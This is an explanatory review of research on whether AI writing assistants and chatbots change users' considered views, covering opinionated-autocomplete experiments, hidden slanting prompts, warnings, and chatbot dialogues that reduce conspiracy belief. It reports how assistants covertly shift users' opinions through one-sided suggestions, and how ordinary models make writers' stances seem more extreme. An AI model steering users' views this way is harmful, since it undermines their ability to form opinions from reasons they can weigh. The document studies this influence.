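# Evidence that AI writing and dialogue assistance shifts users' considered views

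## Considered views and how a change in one could be measured

AI writing assistants and chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue whatever a user types. A writing assistant suggests words or whole sentences while a person drafts, and a chatbot holds a conversation. Either can favour one side of an issue, by design or because of an unintended slant from its training. In many experiments, people who use these tools often report different opinions afterwards. It is much less clear whether their considered views change, because someone can give a different answer a few minutes after a task and still hold their original view a month later, after having time to think it over.

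For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an autocomplete tool that the researchers had set to suggest text supporting one side. In a survey afterward, 35% of those who wrote alone said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose tool suggested text supporting that view.

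Considered views are those that people hold after weighing reasons in good conditions and would still hold after thinking again. The survey answers alone can't show whether this gap reflects a change in such views, because the same answer could arise in several ways. Some participants may have met a new argument and found it good. Others may have had no opinion until the survey asked for one, and inferred it from the sentences they had just written. A few may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly.

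The difference matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. Because people's immediate wishes are often hasty or ill-informed, some proposals would have the system aim for the conclusions a person would reach after reflection. If the AI also helps the person reflect, it may shift the conclusions that are supposed to guide it.

### Attitudes, beliefs, values and reflection

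An attitude is a stated evaluation of an issue, policy or person, usually given as an answer on a rating scale. A factual belief is about how things are, such as the belief that heavy use of social media makes teenagers sleep less, and evidence can count for or against it. A value is a general standard by which a person judges many issues, such as fairness or liberty. Attitudes tend to depend on both factual beliefs and values. Someone may favour regulating social media companies because they believe the platforms spread falsehoods and because they care about honest public debate, and their attitude can change if either the belief or the value does. A researcher who measures only the attitude cannot tell which of the two changed.

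The idea of a considered view comes mostly from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked which moral judgements a theory of justice should fit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls counted only judgements that people make when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge well. They should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should not stand to gain or lose by the answer. Participants in the autocomplete experiment had no stake in whether social media was judged favourably, but they earned a flat $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes on average, so thinking for longer lowered their hourly pay.

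Rawls also discarded judgements that people make with hesitation. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz objected that low confidence makes a judgement likely to be abandoned during reflection but is no reason to exclude it beforehand. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person with far-right commitments who feels a faint, unsure pull towards equality; excluding the pull would only protect the commitments. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as a topic partly because opinions on it are not so entrenched as to limit debate. Many of their participants may therefore have had no considered view to change under Rawls's stricter rule, but under Raz's they had the beginnings of one, and the assistant may have influenced which way it developed.

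Rawls's method starts from considered judgements. The person next looks for general principles that would explain them, finds that some do not fit, and revises principles and judgements until they agree, a state that Rawls called reflective equilibrium. For example, someone who thinks that platforms should take down lies about vaccines, and also that no authority should decide what is true, will have to limit one judgement or find a principle that allows both. In a narrow equilibrium, the person only makes the opinions they started with consistent. To reach a wide equilibrium, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant background theory, such as psychology or economics. Rawls doubted that anyone could fully reach a wide equilibrium, so a view can be more or less considered. He regarded even firm convictions as "provisional fixed points", and a person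 who reflects may end up with a radically different sense of justice, so a large change of mind does not prove that someone was improperly influenced.

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, observed that people want things and also want to have or not have certain desires. He called the wish that a particular desire should move one to act a second-order volition. To illustrate, he imagined three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving and fights it. The willing addict is delighted with it and would restore it if it faded. The wanton addict has no view about which desire should move them to act. All three take the drug, but only the willing addict has made the desire their own.

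Applied to opinions instead of desires, this idea gives a usable notion of reflective endorsement, which means approving of one's own view, or of how one came to it, after examining it. But the influence that shaped the view may also have shaped the person's judgement of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the objection that a manipulated or oppressed person's judgements about themselves can be just as tainted as their everyday decisions, and that appealing to a still higher level of approval starts a regress. Frankfurt later tried to stop the regress by appealing to decisive commitment and then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, to "satisfaction", an absence of restlessness or resistance towards one's motives. But a skilful influencer could presumably produce satisfaction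 too. John Christman and Alfred Mele instead added conditions on history, so that whether a view is one's own depends partly on the process that led to it.

### Giving reasons and getting around them

A person can come to hold a view through persuasion or manipulation. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as forgoing that process by deceiving them. Philosophers have struggled to turn this contrast into a definition, and *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers many of their attempts.

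One popular proposal defines manipulation as hidden influence. This fits a medical example in which, some evidence suggests, patients are more likely to choose an operation when the surgeon cites a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. The two figures carry the same information, so no reason could justify a different choice, and few patients would notice what had swayed them. But nagging and guilt trips are manipulative too, and they are obvious to anyone. Defining manipulation as pressure short of force covers nagging but not the hidden cases, while defining it as trickery, broadly meaning leading someone into a false belief, a misplaced emotion or lopsided attention, covers many hidden cases but not nagging. Moti Gorin instead proposes that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, which means a person could be manipulated while reasoning perfectly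 well.

*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a case that doesn't fit neatly on either side. A speaker argues for something they believe and can justify, but withholds a true piece of evidence for fear that it would mislead the listener. The listener can inspect every reason the speaker gives, but not the evidence left out.

An opinionated assistant, a writing assistant or chatbot that favours one side of an issue, works in a similar way. The writer sees each suggestion and can delete it, but does not see the suggestions a balanced tool would have made. Jakesch and colleagues use the term "latent persuasion" for making some opinions easier to express than others without openly arguing for them. They also point out that a model may be opinionated by accident. An accidental slant is not manipulation under any definition that requires intent, but the writer still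 sees the same one-sided suggestions. Whether a view is considered seems to depend on whether the person could weigh the relevant reasons, regardless of whether the slant was intended.

### Five tests and where they go wrong

These ideas suggest five tests of whether a considered view has changed: whether the change lasts, spreads to related beliefs or conduct, survives disclosure of the influence, survives opposing arguments, and affects values as well as factual beliefs. Any of these tests can be wrong, and they can give conflicting results.

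The test of duration comes directly from Rawls, whose method drops judgements that are not stable over time, as Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it. A shift that disappears within a week was probably a mood or a fresh memory. But a lasting shift can rest on a false claim. If a chatbot falsely tells a man that a vaccine killed dozens of people in a trial, and he never checks, he may oppose the vaccine for years because of a claim he would reject if he knew the truth. Good changes can also fade, because people forget the arguments that convinced them and return to old habits of thought.

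When a change of view spreads to related beliefs and conduct, it is a sign that the person has connected the new view with the rest of what they think. Someone who has come to believe that social media harms society might answer differently about regulating it, or use it less. Yet a person can also make their beliefs fit together by ignoring whatever does not suit them, which the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations". Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, asked that background theories have some support of their own and not just repeat the judgements they are meant to back up. By the same reasoning, a related belief that the person has only deduced from the new opinion adds little evidence that the opinion is a considered one. Conduct can mislead too, since an unwilling addict takes the drug every time despite a settled wish not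 to.

Researchers can test whether a new view survives disclosure by telling participants after the task how the assistant influenced them. If people then drop the view, they did not endorse the way they came by it. It is harder to interpret the result when people keep the view. Frankfurt describes in a footnote a willing addict whom somebody else deliberately made an addict, and this person could learn the whole story and still be delighted. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiment, told Scientific American that in later work, warnings before and after the task did not stop attitudes from shifting. Those participants may have been standing by reasons they found good, or they may have been unable to correct for an influence they had never noticed. Some people will also abandon a sound argument just because a biased machine produced it, even though the bias does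 not make the argument unsound.

Indoctrinated views can also survive opposing arguments, so survival alone does not show that a view is considered, even though it seems the closest thing to reflection itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) considers a person whose upbringing has removed the ability to question their own attitudes. Their opinions would survive any debate because they would not consider any objection. A fair test therefore has to include arguments good enough that a reasonable person ought to concede something, and check that the participant does.

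The test about values is best read as a measure of how deep a change of view goes. A woman who wants fewer road deaths might oppose a lower speed limit until she sees good evidence that it would save lives. She then changes sides without changing any of her values, and her new view is fully considered. A change in her values would alter her judgement on many issues at once, but it need not be more thoughtful. Frankfurt allowed that people can be capricious and irresponsible in forming their second-order volitions, and give no serious thought to what is at stake.

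### How experiments measure a change

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different assistants. Jakesch and colleagues had 507 people write unaided, 508 write with the tool that favoured social media and 491 write with the tool that criticised it. Randomly assigned groups are similar on average in everything, including their initial opinions, so a later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the treatment. This comparison measures the average effect on a group but cannot identify which individuals changed their minds.

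If the comparison group writes alone, a difference in views between the groups could come from the assistant's slant or from using an assistant at all. An active control removes the second possibility by giving the comparison group a similar task, such as chatting with an AI about a neutral topic. Comparing two assistants with opposite slants serves much the same purpose.

A baseline measurement puts the same question to participants before the task, which lets researchers track how each person's view changes. But people may feel bound to an opinion they have already stated, so Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for an overall judgement beforehand. At the end they asked participants what they had thought before taking part, and found that the assistant had shifted even these recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread around their average).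 People checking whether an assistant changed their mind may be comparing their current view with a memory that it has also shifted.

Researchers mainly report results as either a change in the share of people who give an answer, as in the move from 35% to 45%, or a change in the average rating on a 0 to 100 scale. Both can be called percentage-point shifts, but they are not interchangeable. An average rise of 5 points could mean that everyone moved by 5, or that one person in ten moved by 50 and the rest didn't move, and these would be very different findings about considered views.

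The other unit is the standardised effect, d, which divides the difference between groups by the standard deviation of the answers:

d = (average of treated group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

If a chatbot raises the average rating by 5 points on a 0 to 100 scale and the standard deviation is 25, then d = 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2. Assuming the answers follow a bell curve, the two groups' ratings would overlap almost entirely, with about 58% of the treated group scoring above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect.

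The value of d depends a good deal on which standard deviation is used. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) used the change in each person's rating on a 100-point scale as one outcome. Changes vary much less between people than ratings do. In that study, a third of a point came to 0.07 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. With that standard deviation, the same 5-point shift would give d = 1.

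Woodley and colleagues mainly studied the demand effect, a change in answers because participants guess what the researchers expect. In one experiment, participants divided a dollar with a stranger, and some first read that the researchers expected people to give more than usual. Of those who read this hint, 57% thought the hypothesis was that people would send a large share, compared with 14% of those who did not. The two groups gave similar amounts, 35 cents and 32 cents on average, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations that chance could easily produce. From all three experiments, with 2,252 participants, they concluded that demand alone is unlikely to explain an effect larger than d = 0.20.

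The effects in the autocomplete experiment fall right at that border, with d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, so their size cannot settle the matter. Participants' guesses about the study's purpose are more informative. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask the key question straight after the writing, and when they asked what the study was about, only about 14% of participants mentioned the assistant's influence on people's opinions.

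## Experiments with biased writing assistants

Jakesch and colleagues ran the first experiment on whether a slanted writing tool changes people's opinions as well as their text. Participants saw a mock-up of a Reddit discussion and typed a reply. Whenever someone in an assisted group paused for three quarters of a second, the software sent their draft to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and displayed a suggested continuation in grey, letter by letter. Participants could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another, or keep typing.

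The slant came from instructions that participants never saw. Before each draft, the software inserted a short text that asked whether social media is good for society and then requested an explanation of why it is good, or why it is bad. GPT-3 then continued the draft as if it were an answer to that request. In early trials, when a writer argued firmly for the other side, the suggestions followed the writer's view instead. The researchers therefore inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, requesting one more sentence on the intended side. With both instructions, raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended view, compared with 62% when GPT-3 only finished a sentence that the participant had begun.

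A separate group of 500 people labelled the opinion in each of the 9,223 sentences that participants wrote. Participants without an assistant argued that social media is good for society in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. Compared with this group, people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 1.83 to 2.30. People with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely as the unassisted group to argue that it is bad (95% confidence interval 1.79 to 2.24).

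Paid participants can finish sooner by accepting whatever text appears, and this explains part of the effect. On a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (social media is good), each assistant moved the average post by 0.29 (d = 0.5). The difference was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 (d = 0.34) among those who took four to six minutes, so the assistants also influenced people who took plenty of time to write five sentences. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and accepted only 11.5% whole, and about one in four accepted no suggested text.

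The effects on the later survey (d = 0.22 and 0.19) were less than half as large as the effect on the posts. Some of that gap may come from measurement, because a single survey answer is noisier than an average over several sentences, and noise lowers d. But the gap would also appear if many people wrote posts that were more one-sided than their own views. In the unassisted group, 35% said social media is good for society, 33% said it is not, and the rest were undecided. With so many undecided, the favourable assistant could have raised the first figure to 45% without moving anyone from one side to the other.

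Few participants noticed the slant. Of those who agreed with the assistant's side, 10% said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced. About 34% of those who agreed and 20% of those who disagreed thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. These comparisons are a little unreliable because the researchers grouped people by the opinion they remembered having before the task, and the assistant had shifted those memories too. Some people who seemed to have agreed with the assistant all along may have adopted its view while writing.

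The survey also had questions about mental health, false information, personal relationships and the regulation of social media companies. Answers to these could have shown whether the change spread to related beliefs, but the paper gives results only for the overall question.

### Baselines, a static list and warnings

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments by several members of the same team, both preregistered, with 2,582 participants in total. Again, attitudes moved towards the assistant's side and most participants were unaware of it.

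In the first experiment, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing in education. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes three groups: one wrote alone, one received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing, and one wrote without autocomplete after reading a static list of the AI's arguments. In the final survey, the researchers mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise the study's purpose.

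Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 5, and those with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its side than those without it, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The standard deviation on such a scale cannot be much above 2, a value it reaches only if half the participants answer 1 and the other half answer 5. Taking the shift as 0.45 points, that extreme case gives

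d = 0.45 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.23

and a more ordinary standard deviation of 1.2 gives about 0.38. Both are above the 0.20 that Woodley and colleagues put as the most that a demand effect is likely to produce alone. The earlier experiment had left this possibility open, so the larger shift is important.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, a long enough gap that few people would feel bound by their first answer. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms, or fracking (a method of extracting oil and gas from rock). The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. When one person began a reply on the death penalty with "In my view", it suggested that the penalty should be illegal because the US constitution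 prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. People given the assistant shifted from their earlier answers towards its position, while the control group did not.

These topics are a harder test than social media, because many people have long-standing opinions about the death penalty. Still, the average shift could come mostly from people who had answered "not sure" the first time.

In the second experiment, the researchers also warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and debriefed others immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift, which surprised the team because similar warnings have helped against misinformation. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, since its sample was split across four topics and several groups. But a general warning may do little because it does not tell writers which suggestions to distrust or what a balanced assistant would have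 offered instead. About three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, so they presumably saw nothing to correct. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that warnings might have to appear alongside the suggestions, while people are writing.

Disclosure does have effects in other settings. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot that argued openly was less persuasive when people saw cues that it was politically biased. In a study of writing tools, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues showed some of their 149 Indian and American participants a chart of values that the researchers attributed to the AI. Those who saw a chart took on average 20% less of their text from the AI. The study measured how much suggested text people accepted, which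 may be a poor guide to their attitudes if suggestions can influence even writers who reject them.

### What writers do with suggestions

The survey results reveal little about what happens between reading a suggestion and reporting a different opinion. To find out, in *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with the same kind of opinionated assistant and interviewed them straight afterwards. Each participant watched a replay of their session. The interviewer paused it when a suggestion appeared, or when the participant accepted or rejected one, and asked what they had been thinking.

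Most participants began by searching their memory for things to say. One thought of friends made during the pandemic, another of friends a spouse had lost over political fights online. Then the suggestions appeared, often before people had finished planning a sentence, and they turned their attention to those. As one put it, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Many were then mainly deciding whether they agreed with the suggested text, which takes less effort than working out what they thought. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing.

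Some participants accepted suggestions without strongly agreeing with them. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others accepted sentences they would not have written, or admired the prose and took it as a sign of expertise. Two began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. After accepting a sentence, people often shortened it or added an example from their own life, but kept its main point. They felt in control throughout because they could delete anything, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant offered.

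Some people resisted. One typed fast so that no suggestions would appear. Two others disliked the assistant's stance and argued against it, but in doing so they wrote about the topics it had raised.

Nineteen interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and people who watch a replay may partly invent the thoughts they report. Bhat and colleagues therefore also analysed keystroke logs from 1,291 of the sessions in the 2023 experiment, which was a reanalysis of existing data and not a replication. Assisted participants took about 31% of their text from the tool on average but finished only around 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for 109 to 112 seconds. Using a simulation, the researchers estimated that the same tool would have shown suggestions to the unassisted group for only 72 seconds, so assisted writers seem to have spent at least 37 extra seconds reading and judging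 them.

The researchers then used a language model to sort suggestions and text into 20 topics, such as loneliness, bullying or keeping up with friends. With the critical assistant, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions, 14.5% of the finished text and 7.5% of the text people typed themselves. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about it by 3.97, and of doing so in one's own words by 1.65. These factors would raise a 20% chance to about 50% and 29%, respectively.

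These last figures may partly reflect the writers' influence on the assistant. GPT-3 continued whatever people had written, so someone already writing about bullying would have received more suggestions about bullying. Comparing the two assisted groups avoids this problem, because people were assigned to them at random. The comparison shows that the assistant influenced which considerations people raised. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about connections across the world.

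### Four explanations

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify a mechanism. Four mechanisms are plausible, and they have different implications for considered views. Someone who changes their mind because of a good argument they had overlooked has done part of what reflection requires, but it is hard to say the same of someone who has merely inferred their opinion from their own essay.

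The simplest explanation for the shift in views is that the suggestions gave participants new information. One interviewee said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the suggestions, and another felt they had learned from the tool that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. Jakesch and colleagues doubted that new information fully explained the shift. If the arguments had gradually persuaded participants, their posts should have moved towards the assistant's side as they wrote, but the posts favoured that side from the first sentence. Most participants were also unaware of the assistant's slant.

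Neither reason is strong. The lean from the first sentence appears in the posts, not in the survey, and writers can accept a suggestion that slants their first sentence while their opinion stays the same. People can also find an argument convincing without noticing that the opposing arguments are missing.

The static list is better evidence. People who read the AI's arguments in a list before writing changed their attitudes less than people who met such arguments as suggestions while writing, so content alone does not explain the full effect. The two groups may also have differed in attention, since text that appears at the cursor in mid-sentence is harder to ignore than a list. In preprint, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* attributed part of the influence to people working biased viewpoints into their own writing. In the published abstract, which appears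 in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, the paper concludes only that easier access to the biased information does not fully explain the influence. This more cautious conclusion fits the evidence better.

The second possible explanation is self-perception, the psychologist Daryl Bem's theory that people without a firm attitude infer what they think from what they have done, much as an observer would. Someone who has just written five sentences against social media may conclude that they dislike it. This explanation fits the many undecided people in the 2023 experiment and the interviews, in which people regarded the finished text as their own. The debriefing partly tests it, because people who learn that a biased tool steered their essay have less reason to treat the essay as a guide to their opinion. The shift should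 therefore have shrunk, but it did not. However, people who did not believe that the tool had steered them would have had no reason to discount what they wrote.

Participants who accepted no suggestions, roughly 30% of the total, could be a further test. Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. Williams-Ceci makes the weaker claim that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants, which could be true of the overall average even if theirs had not changed. They are also a self-selected group, and nobody can tell which people in the control group would have refused every suggestion. If the participants who accepted nothing did shift, they cannot have inferred their opinions from sentences they accepted, but they could have inferred them from sentences they typed, because the suggestions seem to have influenced those too.

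The third candidate is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their conduct conflicts with their opinions, which they can relieve by changing the opinion. Psychologists have traditionally tested this by having people write an essay against their own view. The theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their attitude more than people who feel they have little choice (Sleegers, 2024, *When replication fails*). *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers, Van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this prediction in many laboratories. The team did not replicate the effect of choice, Vaidis says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. But people who argued against their own view did end up with different attitudes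 from people who wrote a neutral essay.

One-sided writing can therefore change attitudes without any AI, and dissonance is probably not the main reason. The interviews are also evidence against dissonance, because people mostly accepted suggestions they agreed with, and one who noticed having drifted from a neutral stance was "fine with it". The replication is also hard to explain by self-perception, in which people infer their views from their own behaviour. An essay that someone had to write reveals little about what they think, and people making such inferences ought to take that into account.

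The remaining candidate explanation is biased scanning, in which people search their memory for points on one side while writing and then recall those points more easily when surveyed about their opinion. This would happen whether or not the writer had a choice. The effect could also persist after a debriefing, because learning that a tool was biased does not supply the arguments it left out. It could even occur in people who reject suggestions, since they have to read them first. The weaker effect of the static list is evidence against the version in which reading is enough. It is weaker evidence against the version in which the writer's own searching changes their opinion, because autocomplete keeps directing that search toward one side as they write.

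Biased scanning therefore fits the results best, though self-perception probably contributes, and no experiment has yet separated the two. An experiment could do so by having participants list arguments on both sides before answering the survey. If biased scanning is responsible, much of the shift should disappear, and if people are inferring their opinion from the essay, most of it should remain. A shift that disappears after people spend two minutes thinking about the other side would be a change in what they happened to have in mind rather than in their considered views.

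### Ordinary assistants, replications and null results

In all three attitude experiments, the researchers deliberately made the assistants one-sided. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to see how much influence was possible, and expected most real products to have a less definite one. They also pointed out that real users return to the same tool repeatedly, and that the same slant may reach millions of people.

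*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is a British study of ordinary models. Each of the 1,501 adult participants responded to three political propositions by rating their agreement, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of these inputs, and participants had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were minor. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own, and in just over half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

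Other people then rated both versions without knowing who or what had written them. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made their writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, though nobody had asked the models to do this. Writers generally said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme, but in a follow-up study, warnings about such distortions did not change how often people edited or which version they preferred. When the researchers selected AI paragraphs that stayed closer to the writer's own stance, the added extremity fell by more than half, and people preferred the AI version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

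These results suggest that approving a text is weak evidence that the writer would endorse it on reflection. Mor Naaman told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that the original idea is his. Participants in the British study had also written their own paragraph first, yet they usually chose one that made them sound more extreme. It may have expressed what they had meant all along, or they may have accepted it because it was well written and they saw nothing to object to. Röttger and colleagues measured how writers came across to readers, which does not show whether the writers became more extreme. They also note that people with more at stake might edit more carefully.

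In other studies too, what people write may differ from what they think. In an experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and those who relied heavily on a language model produced essays with a different mix of conclusions from those who wrote alone. The paper's interpretation is that the essays failed to convey what people thought. That may be right, but the essays would look the same if the model had changed the writers' minds.

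Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, had 123 students in Bangladesh write career plans for fictional graduates whose descriptions differed only in name and pronouns. The researchers compared the share of sentences describing the graduate as independent or ambitious in plans for men and for women. The gap in favour of men was 12 percentage points among students who wrote alone and 24 points among those with a chatbot set to follow gender stereotypes. With a neutral chatbot it was only 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Help from an AI can therefore make writing less biased than people's unaided work, although this study did not measure whether the students' beliefs about men and women changed.

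The clearest null result comes from a 2023 study by Wambsganss and colleagues, in which students wrote peer reviews in German with AI help. Hossain and colleagues explain that neither the suggestions nor the students' reviews showed significant gender bias, so there was probably no bias to pass on. The length of suggestions may also matter. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of tools that suggest one word at a time, cites earlier research in which longer suggestions had more influence on the opinions people expressed.

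The evidence for the shift in attitudes itself still comes from one group of collaborators. They have found it on six topics and with three generations of model, so a fluke is unlikely, but an independent replication would be more informative than a test on another topic. All of their participants used the assistant in a single short session, and the researchers did not check their opinions again weeks later. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift was "likely transient". They later invited participants from the experiment and its pilot studies to a debriefing, which 1,469 people completed. It explained the findings and linked to a balanced overview of the arguments about social media. The researchers invited comments, but they do not report asking again whether social media is good for society.

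## Dialogues that change belief in conspiracy theories

The writing experiments did not follow up with participants, but researchers who study conspiracy theories have gone back to theirs as much as two months after a conversation with a chatbot. Unlike a slanted writing assistant, these chatbots argue openly and give reasons. A conspiracy theory, which explains events as secret plots by powerful people, is also mostly a claim about facts, so researchers can often use evidence to judge whether someone's new belief is better than the old one.

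The best-known experiments are in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). American adults described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, and then the evidence or events that had led them to believe it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, condensed each person's answer into one sentence. Participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers kept those who had described a genuine conspiracy theory and rated it 50 or higher.

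The researchers then randomly assigned these believers to discuss either their theory or something unrelated. For the first group, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo each person's theory, reasons and rating, and told it to persuade the person to give up the belief. Its opening message responded to the evidence the person had cited. Someone who suspected a plot behind 9/11 because of the way a tower fell, for example, might get an explanation of what fire does to steel. The participant replied, and the exchange continued for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The control group had a similar conversation about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and they rated the same sentence again at the end.

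In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% in the control group. After adjusting for initial ratings, the difference was 16.8 points (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7; d = 1.15). In the second, larger experiment, the difference was 12.3 points (d = 0.79). A demand effect alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

These values of d are high partly because of who took part. Only people in the upper half of the scale were eligible, so their initial ratings were close together and the standard deviation was small. In a later experiment with the same design, the standard deviation was 15.6 points before the conversation and 24.6 afterwards. If the 16.8-point difference is divided by the larger figure, the result is

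d = 16.8 ÷ 24.6 ≈ 0.68

which is still large for an eight-minute conversation. But most people did not abandon their theory. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who discussed it finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The rest still thought it at least as likely to be true as false, though often with less confidence.

### Two months later

The researchers recontacted participants from the first experiment after 10 days and two months. Average belief in the theory had hardly changed since the end of the conversation, and the confidence intervals rule out a rebound of more than about three points. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

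This is much stronger evidence of lasting change than any in the writing experiments. The change may also withstand opposing arguments. Over two months, many believers presumably saw more material supporting their theory, from the people and websites that had first convinced them, yet on average their belief did not rise again.

Participants in the first experiment also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, to test whether the change spread. Average belief in the theories that the conversation had not covered fell by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Two months later, the treatment group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level. For theories that a participant had believed at the outset, belief fell by 9.4 points, compared with 3.3 in the control group. The control group's fall is probably regression to the mean, since people who give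 an unusually high rating once tend to give a lower one next time. That leaves about six points as the effect of the conversation.

This spread could have happened in two ways. Someone who finds that the evidence for one theory was weaker than it looked has a reason to doubt similar theories. But participants had heard no arguments about these other theories, and some may have concluded only that the AI or the researchers thought poorly of conspiracy theories in general. In the second experiment, which measured intentions, people who had discussed their theory became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their intention to join a protest in support of the theory did not fall significantly, although few had intended to protest anyway.

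*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, found less spread. The researchers recruited people within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the fatal shooting of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both experiments, a conversation with a Google model lowered participants' belief in their own theory about the event by about seven points more than a conversation about cats and dogs did.

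Two months after the first shooting, police found a gunman on Trump's property. The researchers asked 270 of the original believers about it, and those who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking that the truth would stay hidden from most people. A month after the Kirk killing, the team ran a larger, preregistered follow-up with 872 believers and asked about a recent attack on a church in Michigan. The earlier conversation made no detectable difference to their answers (0.5 points). It seemed to lower belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, but this result was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned. The preregistered study deserves more weight, so the effect on later events is doubtful.

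None of these experiments measured values directly. The Kirk study came closest, by measuring how far people thought political violence was justified. The conversation had no effect on this, but average support in the control group was only about 12 on a 100-point scale, which left little room for it to fall. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also asked people how important each theory was to their view of the world. The effect was smaller among those who called it extremely important, but it was still 5.8 points, so the conversations changed some beliefs that people regarded as central. Nothing suggests that they also changed the standards by which people judge other issues.

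### The correction and the replications

*Science*, which published the 2024 paper, issued an editorial expression of concern about it in 2026. Such notices alert readers to possible problems while the editors look into them. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that problems with the public dataset made some of the reported values hard to reproduce. The authors found that the rules for excluding participants in their analysis code differed from those in the paper, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public data. They sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

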